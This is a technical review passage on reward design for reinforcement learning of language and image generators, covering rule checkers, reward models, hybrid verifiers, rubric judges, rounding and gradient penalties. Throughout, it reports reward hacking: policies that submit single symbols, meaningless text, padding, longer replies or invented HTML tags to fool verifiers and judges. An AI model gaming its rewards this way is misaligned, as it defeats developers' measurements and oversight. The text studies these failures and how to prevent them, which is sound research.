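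The full system, with 7 billion parameters, reached a DINO similarity of 0.921 and an MSE of 0.060, compared with 0.773 and 0.412 after supervised training alone. Reinforcement learning without the correction step achieved most of this improvement, reaching 0.880 and 0.072. The paper doesn't test the parts of the reward separately, so it's unclear how much DINO contributed.

DINO similarity is harder to use for text-to-image generators, because a prompt has many good images and usually no single target. Developers more often use models of human preference. DINO similarity suits tasks in which the generator must show a particular object from a reference photograph, although it can also reward copying the photograph's pose and background. Another approach trains a small classifier on DINO features to tell generated images from reference images, and rewards the generator when the classifier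 mistakes its images for reference images. The classifier keeps training alongside the generator, so a flaw it misses at first may not keep earning a reward.

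## Learned rewards and rule-based rewards

A developer who has a target output (such as an image), an answer key or a set of tests can write a fixed rule for scoring outputs. Without any of these, developers usually use a reward model or a language-model judge. A rule gives few distinct scores, so ties are common. It always gives the same output the same score, but it scores outputs wrongly in cases its programmer didn't anticipate. A reward model gives nearly every output its own score, so almost every group of outputs produces an update. But part of the spread between scores is error, and the errors change as the policy's outputs become less like those the reward model was trained on. A language-model judge that samples its reasoning can also add reward noise, because it may give the same output different scores.

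Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared learned and rule-based rewards in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, using three language models' answers to 250 maths problems whose answers are hard to check. They got verdicts from a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, by accepting every answer that scored above a threshold. The last column gives Youden's $J$, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted.

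| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule checker | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| Math-Verify as set up in the verl toolkit | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

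The best rule checker beats the reward model at every threshold, but the rule checkers differ so much that choosing a good one matters as much as choosing between rules and a reward model.

A threshold also discards much of the information in a reward model's scores, which GRPO uses to compare answers within a group. In the median training group with both right and wrong answers, a right answer outscored a wrong one 92% of the time. In 13.7% of these groups, the ranking was little better than chance.

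The table also helps explain a conflict between studies. In El Mansouri and colleagues' tests, the same reward model mostly erred by rejecting right answers. Those tests included deliberately corrupted answers, which may be easier to spot than a language model's natural mistakes. Whether a reward model accepts too many answers or too few therefore depends on the threshold and on the answers used to test it.

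### Which way each kind errs

When maths checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject right answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three checkers on four maths datasets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. At least 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% to 93% of the right answers. One checker rejected 45° because the answer key gave the angle as π/4. The checkers rejected more right answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of right answers.

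A rule-based checker's accuracy depends largely on its settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. The audit also found a rare false positive, in which one configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

Unit tests tend to err the other way, accepting wrong programs, because they can't cover every input. In one study in the survey, the tests for a set of short Python problems accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger test suite rejected, although only about half of those programs were wrong. In another, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled software-repair tasks. However, 61.9% of the tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference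 solution.

A policy can also exploit a deterministic rule that checks only a proxy for the property that matters. On a logic benchmark, the policy was supposed to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether the predicted labels were right. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model listed the labels without finding a rule. In training, the proxy reward and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250.

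Language-model judges usually accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones ($J$ = 0.50), while a rule checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones ($J$ = 0.90). Judges can also get worse as the models they grade improve, and the share of wrong answers that one judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as this happened. That judge had no answer key, so its error rate may change more than that of a judge with one.

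### Why DeepSeek-R1 used rules for reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes the best-known choice of rule-based rewards over learned ones. An early version, R1-Zero, learned from equally weighted rewards for accuracy and format. Rules checked the answers to maths problems, and test cases checked code. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

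DeepSeek says it avoided neural reward models here because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models to keep up with the policies would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

Tao and colleagues saw such hacking within 100 steps when they trained a policy on AceMath-7B-RM's scores alone, using problems that rules have trouble checking. The average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 in those steps, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and was close to zero by step 150. On problems that rules can check easily, the same reward model raised accuracy to about 80% without a collapse. The reward model had learned from easily checked problems, so it probably couldn't judge the others reliably.

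DeepSeek trained the final R1 model with learned rewards for general requests, which have no answer key. It trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, keeping the preferred and rejected ones similar in length so that the model wouldn't learn to favour long answers. It trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with labelled responses. The second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek applied the preference rewards only in the last 400 because longer use could lead to reward hacking. It also used a graded rule that rewarded the share of words in the right language, which made R1's reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

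### Asking a model only about rejected answers

Rule-based checkers for maths rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one, so a natural hybrid runs the checker first. An answer that passes gets a reward of 1. If it fails, a language model compares it with the reference answer and can overturn the rejection.

Suppose the rule has a false positive rate of $a_1$ and a false negative rate of $b_1$, and the model has rates of $a_2$ and $b_2$ on the answers that the rule rejects. The combined rates are

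$$a=a_1+(1-a_1)\,a_2,\qquad b=b_1b_2.$$

The hybrid can only reduce false negatives and add false positives. On one of the datasets used by Huang and colleagues, the rule rejected 6.5% of right answers, and a small language model accepted half of those. The hybrid therefore improves $J$ on that dataset only if the model accepts fewer than about 3.3% of the wrong answers it is given. On general science questions, where the same rule rejected 53% of right answers, a model that accepted half of those could accept up to about 27% of wrong answers and still improve $J$.

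The group trained Qwen2.5-7B with several verifiers and compared the best checkpoints. One verifier model was an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The second was a copy of that model, fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o. The third, general-verifier, came from another group. The first two results columns give average scores on six maths benchmarks, each after training on a different dataset, and the last gives scores on a science benchmark.

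| Verifier in training | DeepscaleR | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule, then off-the-shelf model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rule, then fine-tuned copy | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rule, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

With the off-the-shelf model, the hybrid gained 2.3 points over the rule alone and took 25.7% more training time. Gupta and Joshi describe a faster version, TinyV, which gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and whose steps took 6% longer.

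Fine-tuning improved the verifier in static tests. Among answers that the rule had rejected, it recovered 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. When the verifier was used to train a policy, however, its rewards jumped after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's scores for the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted. The verifier's rewards and GPT-4o's scores diverged in the same way at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on general science.

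Better scores on the static test didn't prevent this because the test used model-generated attempts to solve the problems, which included few outputs like those the policy later found. Many of Ding and colleagues' image metrics failed as training objectives for the same reason.

Huang and colleagues tested for such weaknesses directly by giving the verifiers 13 kinds of deceptive answer to 471 problems. The fine-tuned verifier accepted nearly empty answers more often than the original did (29.5% vs. 23.6%), and also answers with misleading openings (35.0% vs. 21.7%). But it accepted meaningless text less often (10.6% vs. 20.8%).

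These figures don't explain why the policy hacked only the fine-tuned verifier. The paper suggests that the policy was too weak to find the original verifier's flaws, but a policy with the same starting point found flaws in the fine-tuned one. Averages over many deceptive answers may also be the wrong measure, because a policy needs only one trick that works on most prompts. Chance may also have contributed to the difference, and repeated runs with each verifier would help to test that.

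A *discriminative* verifier, which gives a verdict without writing any reasoning first, was much more robust. In the main probe results, xVerify-3B accepted at most 1.1% of any kind of deceptive answer. In training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and accuracy on AIME reached 21.7%, versus 20.4% for the hybrid with the off-the-shelf model. The paper argues that deceptive text has less influence when there is no written reasoning for it to steer. Larger generative verifiers were less vulnerable on average, but a 72-billion-parameter maths model still accepted 37.8% of one kind of deceptive answer.

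### Ranking answers within the right and wrong groups

A rule-first hybrid still gives only 0 or 1. Tao and colleagues propose HERO, a method that adds learned scores without letting them overrule the checker. It splits the answers to a prompt into those the rule accepts and those it rejects, then rescales the reward model's scores separately within each set:

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha\,u & \text{if the rule rejects the answer}\\ 1-\beta+2\beta\,u & \text{if the rule accepts it,}\end{cases}$$

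where $u$ runs from 0 for the lowest score in the set to 1 for the highest. With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05.

For example, suppose the rule accepts two answers with learned scores of 3 and 7, and rejects two with scores of 1 and 8. Their rewards are 0.95, 1.05, −0.05 and 0.05, which GRPO turns into advantages of +0.90, +1.09, −1.09 and −0.90. The answer with the highest learned score, 8, still gets a negative advantage because the rule rejected it.

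The table shows average accuracy after training Qwen3-4B on 2,000 easily checked problems.

| Reward | Easily checked tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Rule alone | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

Simply adding the two rewards worked less well. The best of three weightings scored 58.7 on the easily checked tests, about the same as the rule alone. The paper says plain addition destabilizes training, but these scores suggest only that it didn't help much.

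HERO's small reward range protects against the reward model's errors only in groups where the rule accepts some answers and rejects others. If the rule rejects all eight answers, their rewards lie between −0.05 and 0.05, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales their differences up to the usual size. The reward model then determines the whole update, whatever the value of $\alpha$. This lets the policy learn even when every answer fails, and most of HERO's benefit came from scoring rejected answers, but it also exposes the policy to the reward model's errors.

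Another run used only training problems where the rule had already rejected a model's answer, so many groups probably had no accepted answers. In that run, HERO's lead over the reward model alone shrank to 1.7 points on easily checked tests and 2.8 points on hard-to-check ones.

The method also gives more weight to prompts on which the learned scores vary widely. In the paper's formula, this weight multiplies every reward in a group by the same number, so dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would cancel it. Yet the paper reports that the weighting raised accuracy on one hard test from 69.4% to 73.2%. The code may apply the weight to the advantages instead. The gain is also within the sampling error, because the test has only 250 problems.

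HERO runs a reward model on every answer, while a rule-first hybrid runs one only on the answers its rules reject. A reward model with 72 billion parameters did no better overall than the one with 7 billion, so the extra computation can stay moderate. Gupta and Joshi describe a more cautious design that uses a learned reward only when every answer in a group fails. This avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the same kind of reward scored all the answers.

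### Rubrics and judges

Rules can't check most advice, explanations or creative writing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify but drops reward models that output a single number. For other tasks, the policy itself judges each output using a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it to generate and judge at the same time. DeepSeek reports that this scoring is robust with only a small amount of human annotation. A judge that learns alongside the policy may keep up with changes in the policy's outputs, but it may also overlook the same errors the policy does.

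Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied rubric rewards with separate judges. If $g_k$ is 1 when the judge finds criterion $k$ satisfied and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The score can take intermediate values even though each criterion is judged pass/fail. The group trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models provided the reference verdicts. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92.1% of both. On science questions, the weak judge wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

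With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. At each checkpoint, the group looked at the criteria that the judge credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

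The rising share of mistakes could partly reflect a lack of real progress. If a judge makes 100 new mistakes in every period while the number of correct new credits falls from 156 to 54, the share of mistakes rises from 39% to 65% without an increase in hacking. But the number of wrongly credited criteria also grew, and both this growth and the gap between the two rewards suggest that hacking increased. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

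Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit for criteria that the answer only partly met, for things it didn't state, or for a related point instead of the required one.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They showed the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This likelihood tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak. They trained only one policy per setting, so the exact timing could vary.

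A more accurate judge can't correct a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's completeness rose by 1.07 points, but its factual correctness fell by 0.85 and its conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and under 9% was on errors and other things to avoid, so the policy could easily raise its reward by writing longer answers full of relevant-looking material.

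A judge's accuracy also doesn't fully determine how well it trains a policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checklist judge was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies. In another study, policies trained with reasoning judges learned to fool the stronger judge meant to evaluate them, so a panel like Mahmoud and colleagues' may miss some hacking too.

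### Preference rewards for image generators

Rewards for image generators often come from either models that predict human preferences or models that check whether an image matches its prompt. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro-1B with several rewards for up to about 3,000 steps. These included HPS, which predicts human preferences; Grounding DINO, which detects objects named in the prompt; and ORM, a language model that judges whether the image fits the prompt.

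Each reward mainly improved what it measured. HPS produced vivid, over-saturated images that matched their prompts less well, and its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. The detector and ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier but smaller gains, and the images were still over-saturated.

Images from every run contained distorted objects, such as duplicated limbs. The group compared 202 pairs of images, one flawed and one not, to see whether the rewards could detect such flaws.

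| Reward | Sound image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

On this kind of flaw, HPS never gave a tie, but its choices were barely better than chance, so its continuous scores mostly added differences that looked random. The detector tied on 71% of pairs, which gave no signal, and was right on 78% of the rest.

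Hong and colleagues call the distortions a universal form of reward hacking. Their evidence shows that training didn't remove the distortions, but not that it caused them. The generator has only a billion parameters and may have drawn distorted objects before training. On the WISE benchmark, realism rose from 0.355 before training to 0.452 after training with HPS and 0.410 after training with the detector.

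The last row of the table shows the group's remedy, ArtifactReward, a vision-language model with a prompt tuned on about 200 images to recognize distortions. Adding it to HPS raised realism further, to 0.576, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.612 to 0.547. Combining it with the detector improved realism, aesthetics and consistency with the prompt. ArtifactReward is also a learned reward and scored the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, so a policy could eventually learn to exploit it too.

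## Whether smoother rewards are easier to exploit

Policies have hacked both learned rewards with finely graded scores and pass/fail verifiers, in the latter case by writing the word "python" or by submitting a single symbol. Fine grading may make hacking easier, because a policy can nearly always raise a continuous score a little by producing more of whatever the reward model scores highly, whereas a pass/fail reward can't increase once an output passes. The question is hard to settle partly because "smooth" has several meanings, and a change that makes a reward smoother in one sense can make it less smooth in another.

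### Three meanings of "smooth"

A reward can be *graded* instead of pass/fail. It can also be *insensitive*, meaning that a small change in the output changes the score only slightly. Training can end at a *flat optimum*, where small changes to the policy's parameters hardly lower the expected reward. Flatness depends on the policy as well as the reward, so the same reward can have both flat and sharp optima.

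A reward often has one of these properties without the others. A reward model that adds points for every "possibly" is graded but reacts to trivial edits. Rounding its scores to whole numbers makes them less finely graded, but usually also less sensitive, because few small edits then change the score. A verifier that accepts any output containing "python" gives only two scores, and a single word can switch between them. Yet once nearly every output contains that word, the policy is at a flat optimum, because a small change in its parameters won't stop it from producing the word.

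### Partial credit for padding and for progress

Suppose a policy can give a wrong answer, a padded answer that partly overlaps with the right one, or the right answer. For a softmax policy with a separate parameter for each answer, the gradient for answer $y$ is again $\pi(y)(r(y)-J)$, where $J$ is the average reward. $J$ is 0.184 with the graded scores below and 0.01 with the pass/fail scores.

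| Answer | Probability | Graded score | Gradient | Pass/fail score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.70 | 0 | −0.129 | 0 | −0.007 |
| Padded | 0.29 | 0.6 | +0.121 | 0 | −0.003 |
| Right | 0.01 | 1 | +0.008 | 1 | +0.010 |

The graded reward pushes the padded answer up about 15 times as hard as the right one, while the pass/fail reward pushes up only the right answer.

At first, the graded reward raises the right answer's probability about four times as fast as the pass/fail reward, because it takes so much probability away from the wrong answer. The right answer's probability rises until the padded answer makes up just over half of the outputs, then falls to about 0.4% by the time the padded answer reaches 98%. Exact gradients would still lead to the right answer eventually, since it has the highest score. But at 0.4%, a group of eight samples would contain the right answer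 only about 3% of the time, so a real run could easily end with a policy that pads.

Now suppose the middle answer is an unfinished version of the right one. The policy takes a useful step 30% of the time, and then completes the answer one time in 30. The three outcomes keep the same probabilities and scores, but the policy now has one parameter for taking the step and one for finishing. The graded reward raises the success rate 6.6 times as fast as the pass/fail reward. If the policy learned to take the step every time, it would succeed 3.3% of the time without getting better at finishing.

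The difference comes from the policy. In the second case, the same parameter makes both the middle answer and the right answer more likely. The chart-marking task that Dong and colleagues used is probably like the second case, since marking a point near the target takes much the same skill as marking the target exactly.

### Rounding the scores of a reward model

Studies that rounded a reward model's scores provide direct evidence that graded rewards encourage reward hacking. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model for emotionally supportive conversation. In one test, the reward model WorldPM-72B estimated the probability that a new reply was better than a reference reply, and the reward was either that probability or the probability rounded to 1 or 0. The rounded reward gave better results and delayed reward hacking.

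The model exploited the reward by writing longer replies, until they reached the maximum allowed length. This worked because WorldPM had learned from preference data in which the better reply was usually the longer one. Both versions of the reward contained this bias toward length, but only with the unrounded probability could a reply that already beat the reference score higher by getting longer.

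Rounding also produces more ties, so fewer groups lead to an update, and slower learning would also delay hacking. The comparison uses training curves from what appear to be single runs, which can't separate these explanations. Another comparison in the same work suggests that a ceiling helps even without rounding. Hacking began after about 3,000 samples with WorldPM's raw score and after about 4,000 with the probability of beating the reference, which isn't rounded but can't exceed 1. PAR, the sigmoid reward, works in a similar way.

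In the same project, finer grading also prevented some hacking. The group trained a second reward model, a language model that reasons before choosing between two replies. Its training reward was 1 or 0 for the verdict, multiplied by a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the reasoning. When the model was trained on the verdict alone, its reward soon levelled off and its accuracy on held-out examples fell, but with the combined reward its accuracy kept improving.

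*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why rounding might help. Many prompts have several equally good answers, but a continuous reward model almost never gives two answers the same score. For example, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers to a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 scored Djokovic −1.3, Farah −19.3, and Jack Sock, who didn't win, −18.8. A policy can learn to exploit whatever causes such gaps between equally good answers.

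The method scores each answer four times, switching off a random 2% of the network's units each time, to estimate how uncertain the score is. It then groups answers whose scores probably differ by less than a set amount, and uses each group's rank as the reward. For the reward model GRM, this raised the share of pairs of equally good answers that count as ties from 41.4% to 78.5%, but lowered the share of unequal pairs in the right order from 97.0% to 82.6%.

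To test the effect on hacking, the researchers trained reward models on pairs of answers, most of which favoured following the instructions while the rest favoured hedging words such as "possibly". When 20% of the pairs favoured hedging, a policy trained on the raw scores hedged more and more and became worse at following instructions. A policy trained on rounded scores hedged less and kept its performance on the main task.

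They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four public reward models and compared raw and rounded scores in 24 settings. Rounding improved the result by more than one standard deviation in ten of them, and the paper reports no significant losses in the others. That is generous to rounding, because in one setting average accuracy on MATH fell from 51.6% to 33.4% when one of the three runs with rounded scores failed. The drop would have counted as a loss if the failed run hadn't also inflated the standard deviation.

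Rounding changes more than the reward's smoothness. If many answers really are equally good, restoring the ties makes the reward more accurate. Ties also stop GRPO from enlarging tiny differences between equally good answers. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation might have given some of the same benefit. The supporting proof assumes that errors are always smaller than half the gap between quality levels. If an error is larger, rounding can put the answer in the wrong level, so that its reward is off by a full step.

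*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared two rewards for coding tasks: a graded reward for the share of tests passed and a reward for passing all of them. Hacking began slightly later with the graded reward, but the difference wasn't significant, and policies ended up hacking about equally often with both.

### A search agent with five rewards

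*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a graded reward that rose while accuracy fell. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Its reward was the sum of five parts: word overlap with the correct answer (F1), a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

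At step 500, the policy gave exactly the right answer 26.8% of the time on average. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and 88% of the answers had support in the retrieved text, but only 19.9% were exactly right. Training collapsed at step 1,302, and collapsed again at step 1,416 after the maximum output length was doubled.

Verma's remedy was to multiply the other four parts, whose sum is $a$, by a gate that depends on correctness:

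$$R=F_1+F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,a,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function that PAR also uses.

Suppose $a$ is 0.5 for a well-supported but padded answer with an $F_1$ of 0.6, and 0 for a plain right answer. Simple addition scores the padded answer higher, at 1.1 compared with 1 for the right one. With the gate, the padded answer gets only 0.79, and a completely wrong answer gets nothing, however well it follows the other rules.

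The gated reward is still graded, so the case doesn't show that grading caused the hack. The original sum rewarded good-looking behaviour whether or not the answer was right, and would have done so even if each part had been pass/fail. Verma prefers a smooth gate partly on the grounds that a sudden one would make training unstable, but the policy gradient doesn't need a smooth reward. The other argument, that a smooth gate gives some credit to answers that are nearly right, is sounder. As a side effect, the gate cancels penalties on wrong answers, so a wrong answer after 20 searches is penalised no more than one after a single search. For web tasks, Verma recommends keeping penalties for invalid commands and loops outside the gate.

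These runs come from one author and aren't fully consistent. In a later ablation, the version without the gate "survives but worse", while word overlap alone led to a collapse and far too many searches. The early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, so some of the drop from 26.8% to 19.9% may be sampling error. Two evaluations of the final model, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, and the book doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

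*LexiHorizon* (2026), a training method for another search agent, uses a similar gate. It multiplies the bonus for searching by the score for the answer and stops increasing the bonus after 30 tool calls. The judge gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, which allows partial credit without relying on the judge for finer distinctions.

### Rewards that ignore padding

A reward can also be too insensitive, if it stays the same when the output gets worse. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task where they could calculate the true reward of every output. The task was to explain why a program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role, with only 124,416 possible combinations, so they could work out exactly which features determined each decision.

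The true reward was mainly an F1 score for the features cited in the explanation. It combines precision $P$, the share of cited features that matter, and recall $Q$, the share of the necessary features that the explanation cites:

$$F_1=\frac{2PQ}{P+Q}.$$

If three features determine a decision, an explanation that cites exactly those three scores 1. An explanation that cites eight features, including those three, has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.55. Both explanations get the maximum score on one proxy, *sufficiency*, which measures only how far the cited features determine the decision.

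The group trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with various proxies. The table shows the true reward on test cases after training, with two figures where there were two runs.

| Reward in training | Type of score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 0.731 |
| Exact | Graded | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Confuses some similar features | Graded | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | Graded | 0.865 |
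| Recall only | Graded | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Graded | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Decision only | Pass/fail | 0.714 |

With sufficiency as the reward, the policy cited more and more features. In the first run, the proxy reward reached 0.940 on the test cases while the true reward fell to 0.667. Training on recall alone caused the same kind of padding. The pass/fail reward for stating the right decision didn't cause padding, but it also didn't teach the policy to explain decisions, because nearly every output passed and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

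Graded rewards gave both the best and the worst results here, which counts against any general rule that grading makes a reward easier to exploit. The hacked rewards differed from the others in having no penalty for citing irrelevant features, and the policy could easily cite more of them.

Before training, the group measured each proxy's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. In the original experiments, the loss of true reward relative to exact training was roughly

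$$\text{loss}\approx k\,s\,u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ the share of training steps that produce an update. The constant $k$ was 1.81 for proxies that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. With a selection error of 0.2 and updates on half the steps, the predicted losses are 0.18 and 0.08.

The average overrating probably matters because these proxies overrated padding in particular. It can't be the direct cause, since the baseline removes any amount added equally to every score. The fit also used only 13 runs that had already finished. When the group repeated the work with other software and hardware, overrating still did more harm than underrating, but the constants fell to 0.565 and 0.175. Sufficiency lowered the true reward in all ten repeat runs, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs.

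### Flat optima and reward accuracy

Smoothness in the policy's parameters may *protect* against hacking. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacks often sit on narrow peaks of the proxy reward. They steer training away from such peaks by penalizing the size of the gradient:

$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2.$$

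The penalty's own gradient involves second derivatives, which are expensive to compute for a large network. The group estimates it by taking a small step of length $\varepsilon$ times the gradient $g=\nabla J(\theta)$ and measuring how much the gradient changes:

$$\frac{\nabla J(\theta+\varepsilon g)-\nabla J(\theta)}{\varepsilon}\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\nabla\|g\|^2.$$

Both gradients use the same sampled outputs, so computing both adds little time. In one set of runs on maths problems, generating the outputs took 7.4 seconds per step, and the update took 0.15 seconds instead of 0.06.

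The theory connects flatness to the accuracy of the reward in two stages. It treats an output as a point in a continuous space, drawn from a normal distribution around a mean that depends on the parameters. Suppose a change in the parameters can move that mean a distance $D$ without lowering the expected proxy reward by more than $\ell$. Then the slope of the proxy reward at the mean is at most

$$\frac{\ell}{D}+\frac{MD}{2}+M\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|,$$

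where $M$ limits how fast that slope can change and $Z$ is the random part of the output. On a wide, flat optimum, $\ell/D$ is small, so nearby outputs seldom get very different scores.

The second stage assumes that the true reward changes by at most $L\delta$ between outputs no more than $\delta$ apart. If the proxy scores of such a pair differ by more than $K$, and $K$ is larger than $L\delta$, the proxy must be exaggerating the difference. Let $q$ be the share of pairs for which this happens. The reward model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts preferences, then exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

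$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,q.$$

With $K=2$, $L\delta=0.5$ and 10% of pairs affected, the excess is at least 0.013. This lower bound is small compared with 0.693, the loss from guessing at random.

A proxy can rank two outputs correctly and still be inaccurate in the sense used in this argument, because exaggerating the gap between them also produces excess loss. Steep differences imply errors, but a proxy without them may still be wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a flat but wrong optimum. They say they know of no reward that has one, but the "python" verifier appears to have one.

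The experimental results were more encouraging than the theory suggests. The first row of the table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. The other rows show percentage accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems.

| Reward and model size | No penalty | Drift penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
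| Rules, 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The judge was a small language model that scored answers from 1 to 5. Without a gradient penalty, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient grew as the hacking began. Adding the penalty prevented this.

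All the runs in a row used the same reward, so differences between rewards can't explain these results. But the penalty also changes how fast different behaviours spread. In the one-parameter policy with success rate $p$, it multiplies the speed of learning by

$$1-2\gamma\,p(1-p)(1-2p).$$

With $\gamma=1$, learning is 19% slower at a success rate of 20% and 19% faster at 80%. The penalty would slow the spread of any rare behaviour that earns more reward, whether a hack or a real improvement, so some of the protection may come from delaying hacks. The group tuned each method separately, so a difference in learning rate is less likely to be the whole explanation.

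Another experiment links flatness to accuracy more directly. The group regularly replaced the frozen model in the drift penalty with the current policy. After each replacement, the gradient grew and then shrank, and the reward model's loss fell as the gradient shrank. For a 1-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts, these resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. A weaker drift penalty didn't achieve the same result, although in theory it should lead to the same best policy. For the strongest of the four models tested, resets made little difference (82.5% without, 82.0% with). The gradient and the loss might also fall together because the policy is changing less by then.

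### Updates that survive a change in the reward model

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much the reward model could change before an output's advantage changed sign, which would reverse the update. They look for outputs where a small change would be enough, because training reinforces a bad output if its advantage is positive when it should be negative.

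Most reward models turn an output into a list of features $h$ and calculate the score as a weighted sum of them. If only those weights can change, the smallest change that flips the sign of advantage $A_j$ has length

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|},$$

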